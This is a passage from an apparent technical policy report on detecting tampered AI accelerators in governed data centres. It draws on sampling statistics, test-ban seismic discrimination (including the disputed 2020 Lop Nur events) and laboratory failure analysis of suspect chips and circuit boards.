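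A recount reveals missing and exchanged accelerators, but not one that somebody altered and put back. To find altered accelerators, inspectors examine a random sample, using the same formula as for missing items to set its size. The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one altered accelerator if 1% have been altered.

| Group of accelerators | Altered, at 1% | Sample needed |
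|---|---|---|
| The aisle: 2,520 | 26 | 275 |
| The hall: 10,080 | 101 | 295 |
| The whole site: 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 |

The required sample hardly grows with the size of the group because each accelerator drawn has about a 99% chance of being unaltered, however large the group is. The chance that 300 drawn accelerators are all unaltered is therefore about 5% (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times).

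Whether 1% is the right target depends on the length of the gap. If altering one accelerator took four person-hours, ten people could have altered 100 in 40 hours, or ten in a four-hour outage. Finding at least one altered accelerator would take a sample of 75 if 100 in the aisle had been altered, and 653 if ten had. Short gaps therefore require the largest samples even though less tampering could have happened, so an inspectorate might reasonably accept intact seals as sufficient after them.

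Inspectors have to choose accelerators individually rather than by rack. A random 275 from the aisle would average about eight per rack, so inspectors would have to open and later reseal all 35 racks. Examining four whole racks instead would cover 288 accelerators and break only four seals, but if all 26 altered accelerators were in one rack, the inspectors would have only an 11% chance of opening it. If each examination took a person-day, the sample of 275 would take one inspector well over a year. Doing this after all 88 outages would need about 115 full-time staff, so remeasurement can't be the routine response to camera faults.

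### Remeasuring a chip

Nuclear inspectors can measure the material that the rules limit. They can weigh plutonium, detect its radiation from outside the container with their own instruments, and send a small sample to a laboratory while leaving the rest intact.

The rules for a governed accelerator concern what it can do, which no instrument can measure directly. Remeasuring one would mean comparing several things with a trusted record: photographs or X-ray images of the board, a cryptographic fingerprint of its firmware, a signed message, its answers to known calculations, and its speed and power draw on a standard job. Several of these checks rely on the suspect device's own answers. Dissecting the chip would reveal more but destroy the accelerator.

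The IAEA divides defects in nuclear items by size. In a gross defect, all or most of the material is missing, in a partial defect some of it is, and in a bias defect only a small fraction is. An empty slot or a dummy board resembles a gross defect, and inspectors would find it easily. Altered firmware, or a small change inside the chip, is closer to a bias defect. Inspectors can compare the grams missing in a plutonium bias defect with the known error of their scales, but a small change to a chip may leave its weight, serial number and nearly all its outputs unchanged.

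The 95% in the table assumes that inspectors recognise every altered accelerator they examine. If they recognised only half, a sample of 300 would succeed 78% of the time, and they would need to examine about 600 to reach 95%. If their tests could not detect the change, a larger sample would not help.

False alarms matter as much as missed tampering. If the tests wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered accelerators, a sample of 300 from an honest site would contain at least one flagged accelerator 95% of the time. A perfect test would flag at least one just as often at a site where 1% had been altered. If the tests wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the honest site's sample would fall to 3%.

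An inspectorate can prepare for a failure by photographing and testing every accelerator at installation. It can then compare each one with its own earlier record, which avoids mistaking ordinary differences between boards for alterations. It can also mix deliberately altered boards into the examiners' work, as with seeded alarms, and count how many they recognise. The result would show what sample size is needed for a 95% chance of detection, at least for the kinds of alteration included in the test.

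## Sorting ambiguous signals: how test-ban monitors separate earthquakes from explosions

Examining a suspect accelerator is useful only if some measurable feature differs between ordinary wear and tampering. Seismologists use the term "discriminant" for a feature that separates an innocent cause from a forbidden one. They have been looking for discriminants since the late 1950s, because earthquakes and underground nuclear tests both shake the ground, and governments that want to ban the tests need to tell them apart.

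The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. It can't enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including China and the United States. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, already runs the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network that records vibrations in the ground, oceans and air and samples the air for radioactive substances. According to the CTBTO (2026), 307 of the 337 planned facilities are operating, and the system can identify nuclear explosions down to the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

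Nearly all the signals that seismic stations record have innocent causes. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that the CTBTO's International Data Centre listed more than 5,000 events between 2003 and 2025 in a part of Central Asia that includes Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. China's last declared test was in 1996. If a discriminant had wrongly classed 1% of those events as explosions, governments would have faced about 50 false alarms in 23 years.

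### How an explosion differs from an earthquake

Location is the simplest way to separate earthquakes from explosions. Seismologists estimate where a wave started by comparing its arrival times at several stations. The estimate has an error ellipse, the area that probably contains the source, which can be large for weak events. On 13 June 1995, an event of magnitude 3.4 seemed to come from the sea about 100 km west of Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its test site. But the ellipse was so large that the source could have been on land, according to NORSAR's *The seismic event on Novaya Zemlya 13 June 1995* (1996).

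An event 50 km down must be natural, because the deepest hole ever drilled reaches only about 12 km. But measuring depth takes a station close to the source or a clear echo from the surface above it, and many small events have neither. According to *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the American think tank CSIS, the US Geological Survey recorded a magnitude 4.1 event in western China on 22 June 2020, at a depth of 10 km. Kitov reports that the data centre listed an event at the same time, almost certainly the same one, with magnitude 3.87 and a depth of zero. Both depths are probably default values, which seismologists enter when the recordings don't show how deep an event was.

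A third discriminant compares two measures of an event's size. Body-wave magnitude comes from P waves, the first to arrive, which travel through the Earth's interior. Surface-wave magnitude comes from slower waves that travel along the ground, with a crest about every 20 seconds. An explosion starts in a small volume of rock and is over very quickly, so it puts less energy into these surface waves than an earthquake, which moves a much larger area for longer. At the same body-wave magnitude, an explosion's surface-wave magnitude is typically about one unit lower, so its surface waves are about ten times weaker. The comparison works well for large events, but the surface waves from small ones are lost in the background noise.

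For small events, seismologists rely more on the ratio of P waves to S waves. P waves compress the rock along their path, and S waves shake it sideways. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces mostly P waves, while in an earthquake the two sides of a fault slide past each other and produce strong S waves. The difference is less clear in practice because explosions also crack the surrounding rock, which creates some S waves, and earthquakes send out more P waves in some directions than in others. An earthquake may therefore look like an explosion at one station, so seismologists prefer to average the ratio over stations in several directions.

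Test-ban monitors also compare a new event with old ones from the same area. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that Central Asian stations' recordings of a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of China's past nuclear tests. This comparison was possible only because the archive held recordings of both earthquakes and nuclear tests.

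None of these methods can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one, since both push the rock outwards, but radioactive gas can. Nuclear fission produces radioactive xenon, which doesn't react with rock and can seep up through cracks. A station may detect it days later and far away, as one in Canada did after North Korea's first test in 2006. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts look at the proportions of its isotopes and at where the wind came from. The gas is strong evidence because it is produced differently from the shaking and detected by different instruments. Its absence proves little, since no station detected xenon from North Korea's second test in 2009. The evidence also fades quickly, because half of any xenon-133, the isotope that analysts use most, decays in about five days.

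### What screening removes

The data centre's software looks for sudden increases in ground shaking at each station. It then searches for a single source that could explain signals at several stations and puts the results in a series of automatic lists. Analysts check the last list and publish a Reviewed Event Bulletin. According to Kitov, about 60% of the bulletin's entries start from that list, and the rest come from other procedures, including analysts' own searches. Around Lop Nur, the bulletin is complete only above about magnitude 4, so it omits many smaller events.

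The data centre then screens the events. The treaty's protocol lists the features it may use, including depth, the two magnitudes and the relative strength of different waves. For each feature, the centre compares the measurement with a threshold it set beforehand, allowing for measurement error. If an event is clearly too deep to be an explosion, or its surface waves are clearly too strong, the centre treats it as natural and screens it out, and it keeps all other events on the list.

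The remaining events are therefore not suspected explosions. Many are small earthquakes whose surface waves are too weak to measure, so the most reliable test can't screen them out. Screened-out events stay in the full bulletin, where any government can re-examine them. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, points out that the protocol leaves the final judgement on what an event was to the treaty's member states and has no provision for calculating an explosion's yield. This division of labour protects the data centre's staff from having to accuse one of the governments that pay them.

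A dividing line fixed in advance can be in the wrong place. North Korea's tests in 2006 and 2009 produced stronger surface waves than seismologists expected from explosions of that size, which made them look more like earthquakes than most earlier tests had. Researchers then proposed a more cautious line. The error was easy to find because the old line was already known.

### The Kara Sea event of August 1997

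On 16 August 1997, stations in northern Europe and Russia recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5, and early estimates placed it near Novaya Zemlya. The region has few earthquakes, and American intelligence had noticed activity at the Russian test site there, so American officials suspected that Russia had carried out a nuclear test. American newspapers were reporting their suspicions by the end of the month. Russia said it was an earthquake.

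Seismologists then added recordings from more stations, which moved their estimate of the location to the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site. They also found a smaller event from about the same place a few hours later, as one would expect after an earthquake. In November, the CIA released an outside panel's conclusions that the event was almost certainly not nuclear and had no connection with the activity at the test site.

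The first suspicion was reasonable given the preliminary location estimate, but officials had treated that estimate as settled. The event and the activity at the test site were both real and seemed to confirm each other, although they had separate causes. Resolving the question took about 11 weeks, even with good recordings from several countries.

### Two very small events in June 2020

In Geneva on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, said that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the treaty. The same day, Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, replied that the monitoring system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged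 test, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026).

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75. "There is very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion," he said, as quoted in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). He also ruled out a mining blast and an earthquake, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. He alleged that China had weakened the shaking by setting off the device in a large underground chamber.

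Later that day, Floyd reported that the monitoring system had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so the CTBTO couldn't assess their cause confidently from these data alone. Osugi finds it unclear why the organisation hadn't mentioned the events before. The two statements are compatible, since the first denied only that any event looked like a nuclear test, but many readers must have taken the second as a retreat. The CTBTO could have avoided this by reporting what its instruments had detected separately from what it could identify.

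NORSAR, an independent Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the same signal and published its findings on 19 February, but could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated that an explosion of that strength would have been equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, about 30 to 170 times smaller than the system can reliably identify. The table shows how each discriminant performed.

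| Discriminant | What was available for 22 June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Location | Two estimated points, which are about 60 km apart; NORSAR could not fix the position tightly |
| Depth | Too few recordings for a reliable estimate |
| Surface waves | Too weak to measure in an event this small |
| P waves against S waves | Strong P waves, as from an explosion, but at one good station only |
| Radioactive gas | No detection that anyone has announced |

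The only discriminant pointing to an explosion was therefore the one that is least reliable at a single station. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have produced the signal. In his view, nothing the United States had published about the signal proved that it came from an explosion, that it was nuclear or that it originated at the test site.

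SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German research institute, makes the best case for the American claim. It interprets the two events as an explosion and the collapse of the underground chamber 12 seconds later. If the chamber weakened the signal, the true yield would have been at least 200 to 400 tonnes, too much for the chemical explosions that the treaty allows in weapons research. But the argument is circular, because the yield is that large only if there was a chamber. Without one, the signal fits a small chemical blast or an earthquake. If the chamber collapsed where the device exploded, the two events should also have the same location. Their estimated locations are 60 km apart, which doesn't support the idea but doesn't refute it either, because neither estimate is precise.

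SWP accepts that the evidence is inconclusive but takes the allegation seriously, partly because China has not offered a convincing alternative explanation. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing. Neither government has published the evidence that might settle the matter. The United States has not said whether it has intercepted messages or air samples, and China keeps most recordings from its large seismometer network closed to outsiders. Paul Richards, a Columbia University seismologist who also worked on the 1997 event, told Science that Chinese colleagues surely have suitable data and that others should encourage China to share them.

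Kitov searched data the CTBTO already had, comparing new recordings with those of known past events. This method can reveal signals too weak for the usual software. For 21 to 23 June 2020, it found 30 events in the region, one of which was in the official bulletin. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, compared with about 11 expected by chance, and most were in places with a history of activity. Kitov concludes that most were probably mining or other industrial work. No analyst had checked these automatic results, but they suggest how many innocent events are too small for the bulletin to record reliably.

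The treaty has procedures for consultation and on-site inspection, but states can't use them until it enters into force. Osugi adds that if it had been in force, China could have given advance notice of large chemical explosions, a voluntary measure under the treaty that prevents misunderstandings. That measure applies only to blasts of 300 tonnes or more, so it wouldn't have covered one as small as NORSAR estimated.

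Later accounts lost some of Floyd's caution. Floyd had spoken of "seismic events", but the Spanish news agency EFE called them "detonations" in its headline, *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China*, and SWP's paper calls them "explosions". An inspectorate that reports an "anomaly" at a data centre should expect its wording to be strengthened in the same way, and could include the innocent explanations it hasn't ruled out in the same sentence.

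### What an inspectorate for chips could copy

The most useful practice to copy from test-ban monitoring is choosing discriminants, the features used to tell one cause from another, before any dispute. After an alarm, anyone who wants a particular answer can search the records for a feature that supports it. If inspectors check ten independent features of a healthy accelerator, and each has a 5% chance of looking suspicious by accident, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. An operator could search just as selectively for signs of an innocent fault, such as a failed fan.

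A list written in advance limits both the inspectorate and the operator. For each kind of alarm, it would state which features count, how inspectors measure them and which result clears the accelerator. For example, a missed "all OK" message might count as innocent only if the driver's log contains a matching fault code, the accelerator responds after a restart, and it signs a test message with its original key. If the inspectorate later has to change the list, it can apply the new version to future cases and publish the results that both versions would have produced for past cases. Otherwise the operator could reasonably suspect that the change was aimed at it.

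Screening should also work in one direction only, as it does in Vienna. A rule may label an alarm innocent, but failing to meet the rule is not evidence of tampering, because the necessary measurement may be missing. Cleared alarms would stay in a full record that governments could re-examine. If a bad triage rule hid a whole class of real cases, an outside analyst could still find the mistake years later.

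To answer a new accusation about an old alarm, the inspectorate must keep the raw data, not only its conclusions or the operator's summaries of its logs. NORSAR and Kitov could test the American claim more than five years after the event because the recordings still existed. Accelerator logs are harder to share than earthquake recordings because they can reveal a company's work. The inspectorate could give them, under a duty of confidentiality, to a few laboratories that the operator and the other parties have each nominated.

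Several analysts are better than one at catching mistakes, but they can't make up for missing data. In 2026, officials and scientists from several countries disagreed about a signal that only one station had recorded well. If that station had been sending no data, as happened with several Russian stations for a time in 2019, there might have been nothing to analyse. Similarly, five laboratories that study the log of a single sensor all rely on the same evidence.

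The CTBTO's 500-tonne figure is worth copying too. Because the organisation had published what its system can identify, it could decline to judge the 2020 events without seeming to take sides. An inspectorate for chips could publish a similar limit, such as the smallest number of altered accelerators at a site that it expects to find with 95% probability. For cases below the limit, it would report what it had detected without judging the cause.

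### Where the comparison fails

Geological faults slide and explosions push outwards just as they did in 1960, so Cold War recordings still help seismologists interpret new ones. But accelerator faults change with each generation, as the Delta records showed, so a discriminant that works on one generation can be useless on the next. The inspectorate would have to retest its list of discriminants for each generation, and perhaps after major firmware updates, when it would have the fewest records to use.

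The rate of earthquakes near a test site can change. Yeni Şafak's *North Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* reports that researchers found 1,399 earthquakes around North Korea's test site in 17 years of recordings, and that activity increased after the last and largest test in 2017. The area previously had very few earthquakes, but their rarity is no longer a good reason to suspect that a signal came from a test. Mediafax's *Cutremure tot mai frecvente în zona testelor nucleare din Coreea de Nord* notes that such lasting effects make monitoring harder, but that the researchers found no evidence of a test after 2017.

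Test-ban monitors also have seismic records of many past nuclear explosions. By SWP's count, the United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. Nobody has comparable records of tampered accelerators. An inspectorate could describe what innocent faults look like but would have to guess what tampering looks like, so it could say that an accelerator is unusual but not that it resembles known cases of tampering.

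Reliable labels are scarce even in ordinary seismology. In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025), researchers trained software to recognise different kinds of event in the Pacific Northwest. They had 15,407 recordings of surface events, such as rockfalls and avalanches, but analysts had labelled most of these from the signals alone. The researchers therefore also tested the software on 245 surface events from around the world that others had verified by different means. An inspectorate that trained software on its own closed cases would need a similar check.

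Nobody disguises an earthquake as something else, either, but an operator that tampers would want the result to look like a fault, and it could learn from a published list which features inspectors examine. The inspectorate can reduce this risk by choosing features that the operator doesn't control, such as the maker's records or readings from the inspectorate's own sensors. It can also keep the exact thresholds confidential and lodge a sealed copy with a third party, so that the operator could check after a dispute that nobody had changed them.

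Staged cases can partly fill the gap in the library. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). An inspectorate could have a laboratory alter some accelerators of each new generation, record what every sensor and test shows, and compare the results with those from accelerators that failed on their own. The inspectorate would have to guard the results closely, since they would also show which alterations its tests had missed.

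## Examining a suspect chip in the laboratory

At the example site, a remote check would clear all but three or four of the 365 false tamper alarms a year. The accelerators behind the remaining alarms, and any that someone has tampered with, are worth sending to a laboratory. Failure analysis, the procedure electronics engineers already use to find out why a part broke, can often show that an accelerator failed for an ordinary reason. But it begins by reproducing the failure, and an altered accelerator may have no failure to reproduce, since whoever altered it probably wanted to keep using it.

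A related procedure, destructive physical analysis, suits that case better. Engineers take working parts from a batch, examine them inside and out, and compare them with the design. *Destructive Physical Analysis (DPA) of Electronic Components* (Lilani, Devaney and colleagues, 2025), a training presentation on the American military standard for this work, lists counterfeit investigations among the procedure's uses. An inspectorate needs both procedures, because an accelerator can have both a worn-out memory chip and an alteration.

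### From the rack to the test bench

Before removing the board, inspectors copy the server's logs, which a restart may overwrite, and photograph the accelerator in its rack. They then seal the accelerator in a numbered bag and keep a custody record of everyone who holds the bag, when they received it and what condition it was in. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Examining and Preparing Items That Are or May Become* (2022), a forensic standard for evidence in lawsuits, warns that a break in this record can be grounds for challenging the evidence. The operator could then say that the inspectors had made any marks found on the chip.

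Analysts look at the board closely before they handle it. *Failure Analysis of Electronic Parts* (Anstead and Goldberg, 1975), a manual from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, mentions devices that failed because a wire almost too small to see had stuck to the outside of the package. Ordinary handling could have knocked the wire off and removed the evidence of what caused the failure. Analysts therefore photograph the surface under a microscope and write down every marking before they look for dirt, foreign material, heat damage, poor seals and signs that somebody has changed the markings.

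Electrical tests come next. The analysts first try to reproduce the reported failure under the reported conditions, then test more widely. In one test in the NASA manual, they apply a small voltage between each pin and every other pin, and compare the resulting curves with those from a good device. A chip with 16 pins has 120 pairs. A package with 5,000 contacts would have about 12.5 million, so a laboratory testing an accelerator would need automatic equipment or would have to test only some of the pairs.

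Analysts check whether a fault gets worse with heat or appears only in the cold, according to *How to Do Microelectronics Failure Analysis*, a guide from the commercial laboratory Infinita Lab. This helps them distinguish mechanical faults, such as a joint that opens as materials shrink, from gradual electrical wear inside the chip.

### Looking inside without opening

X-ray images show broken connections, gaps in solder and the layout inside a sealed package. They can also reveal a component hidden between the layers of a circuit board. X-rays can damage chips, though. Semitracks' *X-Ray Radiography* lists the radiation doses at which common types of device are damaged, and the NASA manual makes a possible exception to X-ray examination for chips built from metal-oxide-semiconductor transistors, the kind in practically every modern processor. A laboratory should therefore finish the basic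 electrical tests before taking X-rays, keep the dose low and record it.

Acoustic microscopy uses ultrasound to find cracks, empty spaces and separated layers. The part must be immersed in liquid during the scan. Lilani and colleagues class the method as non-destructive, which is fair for an engineer checking whether a package is sound. For an inspectorate, the liquid might wash away residue that shows where somebody had soldered. ASTM defines destructive testing as anything likely to alter an item in a way that prevents or impairs later examination, and unplanned immersion could meet that definition. Analysts can avoid this by taking swabs first.

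Accelerators are harder to image than the parts engineers developed these methods for, because the processor and several stacks of memory chips sit together in one package. Thermo Fisher's *Innovative failure analysis solutions for advanced packaging*, a white paper from a maker of laboratory equipment, lists three-dimensional X-ray scans, acoustic microscopy and lock-in thermography for such packages. In lock-in thermography, an infrared camera detects the faint heat that a fault gives off when current passes through it.

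### Opening the package, and who has to agree

To expose the chip, analysts cut off the metal lid or remove the plastic packaging with acid or a laser. They then inspect the surface with an optical microscope and an electron microscope, which magnifies several thousand times. An emission microscope can locate places where as little as half a microamp of current leaks, according to NASA's guide to custom chips for spacecraft. The last step is often a cross-section. Analysts set the part in resin, cut or grind it to the chosen plane, and polish the face.

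Each of these steps destroys something that an earlier test might have used. Acid removes residues from the package along with the plastic, and it attacks copper wires, so careless work can leave damage that looks like corrosion. A cross-section removes all the material on one side of the cut. Analysts who go straight to the microscope may find a burnt spot but be unable to say whether the package above it had been intact. That is why *MIL-STD-883E* (1996), an American military test standard for microcircuits, normally calls for at least two photographs of an opened part before any destructive test.

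ASTM requires a laboratory to warn its client or the item's owner before a test that will use up the evidence. The laboratory also recommends that they notify the other interested parties and let them take part, or watch and make their own record. It doesn't need anyone's consent, and it can go ahead without notice if it has compelling reasons and puts them in writing.

Notifying the operator beforehand isn't enough in a dispute between rival governments, because the accused state would probably reject the result of a dissection it hadn't seen. But if the operator could veto the dissection, a cheat would refuse. The two sides could instead agree on the permitted steps, in order, before any alarm. Before a particular accelerator was dissected, the operator would have a fixed time, such as ten days, to propose a less destructive test that would answer the same question. The laboratory would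 then proceed, with the operator's expert in the room. The chip's maker should be notified too, since opening the package exposes the chip's design.

### What each cause leaves behind

Accelerators wear out in several ways. In electromigration, current gradually pushes metal atoms along the chip's wiring until a gap opens or the displaced metal touches a neighboring wire. The thin insulating layers inside transistors can also break down after years under voltage. In solder fatigue, the joints between the chip and the board crack after enough cycles of heating and cooling because the two expand by different amounts.

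| Cause | What it tends to leave | Easily confused with | What helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromigration and other wear-out | Gaps or bumps in fine wiring; punctured insulation | Overvoltage | Long, hot service; the same damage in other old chips |
| Solder fatigue | Cracked joints; a fault that comes and goes with temperature | A knock in transit | The same joints cracked on boards with a similar history |
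| Overvoltage | Burnt or melted spots, often near power or signal inputs | Wear-out; deliberate electrical interference | Power faults in the logs; damage to neighbouring equipment |
| Heat damage | Discoloured board, separated layers, re-melted solder | Rework | Cooling records; damage over a wide area |
| Authorised rework | Fresh solder, cleaning or flux residue, a newer part | Intrusion | A ticket and photographs that predate the alarm |
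| Physical intrusion | Openings, rework or added parts that no record explains | Unlogged repairs; manufacturing defects | Records from the workshop and maker; other boards from the same batch |

The last two causes may be physically indistinguishable. A technician and an intruder can use the same tools, and the laboratory can only report that somebody replaced a part. Whether that counts as tampering depends on the repair records and who wrote them. An operator could support its case by having its workshop photograph each board before and after a repair and keep samples of its solder and flux, which the laboratory could compare with those on the suspect board.

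Even an unexplained hole can be innocent. Lilani and colleagues describe a transistor that failed because a laser marking machine had burned a hole in its metal lid, letting moisture in. The part had passed a leak test in liquid, and analysts later found some of the test liquid inside. Without the history, a hole and a foreign substance in a sealed package would look suspicious. In *MIL-STD-883E*, a "lot related defect" is a flaw in manufacturing or testing that may repeat across a batch. If other units from the batch have the same hole, the maker probably caused it.

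Overvoltage and worn-out insulation are probably the hardest causes of failure to tell apart, since both can end in a short circuit that melts the spot where it began. According to AnySilicon, a website for the chip industry, optical microscopes can show burn marks, large cracks and corrosion, but many important defects in modern chips are far too small for them to resolve.

### When the laboratory finds nothing

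An examination can fail in two ways. The accelerator may work normally on the test bench, which repair engineers call "no fault found". Or analysts may find the damage but not its cause.

Records from the Delta supercomputer suggest that a laboratory would often find nothing wrong if inspectors sent in every accelerator that misbehaved. Delta's logs held thousands of critical errors, but engineers replaced only four A100s. Most of the other faulty accelerators went back to work after a reset or restart. The share with no fault found should be lower among boards that engineers have already given up on. It also depends on how closely the laboratory reproduces the original heat, load and firmware, so an inspectorate would do better to measure its own laboratory's rate than to use one from another industry.

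Finding no fault is evidence only if it happens at different rates for innocent and altered accelerators. Suppose that analysts find no fault in 30% of innocent boards and 60% of altered ones, because altered boards would often work normally. About one in ten accelerators that fail the remote check has been altered. Finding no fault would raise that chance from 10% to 18%. Finding an ordinary fault would lower it only to 6%, because altered boards break down too. These rates are invented, but they show why a failed memory chip can't clear an accelerator of suspicion. A fault that explains the alarm itself, such as a broken tamper sensor, would be much stronger evidence of innocence.

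### Software that separates wear from tampering

Wilson, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to automate part of this judgement in *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses*. Their Purdue University system, RAPTOR, uses gold particles 75 nanometres wide that dry in a random pattern on a surface. A microscope photographs the pattern when it is new, and software measures the particles' sizes and the distances between them. After the chip has been in use, the pattern is photographed again, and a neural network classifies any change as ordinary wear or tampering. Alexander Kildishev, who leads the Purdue team, told Dumé (2024) in *AI-assisted photonic detector identifies fake semiconductor chips* that telling the two apart was the biggest challenge.

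RAPTOR classified 97.6% of patterns correctly. The best of three simpler methods, which averages the distance from each particle to its nearest match in the other photograph, was correct for 91.2%. The other two scored 54.9% and 58.2%, not much better than chance.

All the wear and tampering in this test was simulated. Wilson and colleagues used 40 real microscope images only to train their software to find particles. They represented natural wear by small random shifts in the particles' positions, and tampering by random shifts plus a disguised tear in the surface. Real wear is more varied. For example, a scratch from a neighbouring server would remove particles along a line, which might look more like the simulated tear than the simulated wear. Wilson and colleagues call for more work on unforeseen kinds of tampering and natural degradation, and Purdue University's *Purdue deep-learning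 innovation secures semiconductors against counterfeit chips* (2024) calls RAPTOR a proof of concept.

The 97.6% is also a best-case figure, the highest accuracy the system reached during validation. Earlier researchers had reported 100% accuracy, under easier conditions, for a method much like the one that scored 91.2% here. The accuracy of these methods therefore depends heavily on which changes the testers simulate.

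Wilson and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate. If RAPTOR were wrong equally often about worn and altered chips, a yearly check of all 100,000 accelerators at the example site would produce 2,400 false alarms. It would catch 49 of 50 altered chips, so even at a site that was certainly cheating, only one alarm in 50 would be real. Used only on the three or four accelerators a year that fail the remote check, it would raise a false alarm about once in ten years. In either case, the maker would have to apply the particles, and somebody would have to photograph them, before the chip entered service, so the method can't help with accelerators already in data centres. It also protects only the surface that carries the particles.

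### Checking a whole circuit board

An accelerator's board carries hundreds of other components, and researchers have studied how to check boards for changes. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor's *SoK*, a review of circuit-board attacks and defences, sorts the methods into two groups. Electrical methods measure properties such as impedance, the board's resistance to alternating current, which tends to change if somebody adds or removes a part. Imaging methods use cameras or X-rays, with software that identifies components, reads part numbers and traces connections.

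Most methods in either group compare the suspect board with a trusted board, called a "golden" sample. Harrison and colleagues note that these are often hard to get. Data sheets rarely describe a component's appearance in enough detail to replace one, and the permitted tolerances are wide. A good test has to detect a small alteration without flagging the normal differences between two untampered boards.

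There is little evidence that any of these methods can do so. Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measured how much a realistic alteration disturbs a board, and they knew of no comprehensive study of how much readings vary with manufacturing and the environment. Most researchers report which test cases their method caught, and each group uses different cases, so an inspectorate can't calculate a false-alarm rate from their results. It would need a trial in which analysts examine untouched, repaired and altered boards from the same generation of accelerator without knowing which are which.

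Harrison and colleagues argue that designers should rely first on cryptography, with chips that prove their identity to each other and encrypt the data they exchange. Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks, most of which would fail against a well-designed and carefully built system of this kind. Simple components such as power regulators can't take part in these checks, so a laboratory with limited time could examine them first.

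The features on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those inside a chip. Cameras and X-rays therefore give a laboratory a reasonable chance of finding a change to the board, while searching for a change inside the processor would destroy it and might still fail.

### Reference samples, design secrets and neutral laboratories

A reference set has to be large enough to include normal variation. Suppose that 5% of honest boards carry a capacitor from a second supplier. A set of 20 reference boards would contain none of these 36% of the time, and the laboratory would then report the capacitor as unfamiliar if it found one on a suspect board. With 60 boards the chance falls to about 5%. Sixty boards at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $1.8 million if the laboratory kept them, but it could photograph, X-ray and test them and return them to service. Installation records, which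 inspectors would also want for recovering from camera failures, would be a better reference still. *MIL-STD-883E* also calls for a baseline drawing that includes every approved design change, and an inspectorate should ask the maker for such a drawing.

The maker has reason to be cautious, because microscope images of an opened accelerator could help a competitor copy it, and a reference set shows which suppliers the maker uses. The laboratory could keep the images under seal and report only whether each feature matches the reference. But a match is only as trustworthy as the reference. If the maker and operator are in rival states, the operator may doubt the maker's samples, and the inspectorate may doubt the operator's. Both sides can avoid this argument by drawing the reference boards at random from ordinary deliveries and sealing them together before any dispute.

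The choice of laboratory raises similar doubts. The maker knows the chip best but would be reluctant to find its own manufacturing defect. A national laboratory has the equipment but belongs to one of the parties. Each side could nominate a laboratory, and the two could write separate reports from the same jointly witnessed images. Agreement between them would be persuasive only if each had done well on seeded cases.

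Time and cost limit how many accelerators a laboratory can examine. Suppose that examining one without opening it takes two person-days and a full dissection takes another 20. Dissecting four suspect accelerators a year would then take about 88 person-days. If the inspectorate skipped the remote check and sent in all 365, the work would take about 8,000 person-days, or 38 full-time analysts. But analysts can stop once they have an answer that both sides accept, and few examinations need the whole sequence. Anstead and Goldberg write that very few failure analyses require even most of the procedures in their manual.

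### Keeping the boards that fail

Ordinary maintenance destroys much of the evidence a laboratory would want. A workshop that reheats a board to replace one part may re-melt the cracked joints that caused the failure. Cleaning removes residues, and reinstalling firmware can wipe the logs. If the board goes back to the maker under warranty, the maker may scrap it. All of this could happen within a week of a failure, leaving an honest operator with nothing to show an inspector who asks three months later.

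The inspectorate and the operator could agree on a rule for preserving failed boards:

1. Before removing a failed accelerator, the operator saves its logs and photographs it in place. It then seals the board in a bag with the repair ticket.
2. The operator keeps each removed board, unrepaired and uncleaned, for 90 days. If the board has an unresolved tamper alarm, the operator keeps it until the inspectorate releases it in writing.
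3. Every quarter, the inspectorate draws a random sample from the store and examines those boards without opening them.
4. The laboratory opens five of the sampled boards a year, and any others that remain doubtful. If several suspect boards have the same damage, it leaves at least half of them untouched for a second laboratory.

The rule covers only boards that leave service, because keeping those that recover after a reset would fill the store in days. At Delta's replacement rates, the example site would remove one or two boards a day, so the store would hold between 90 and 200. Warranty terms would have to allow the delay, or the maker could store the boards under the inspectorate's seal.

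The second half of step 4 is based on ASTM's advice to leave enough material for somebody else to test. Although a single accelerator can't be divided like a powder, a group of accelerators with similar failures can be.

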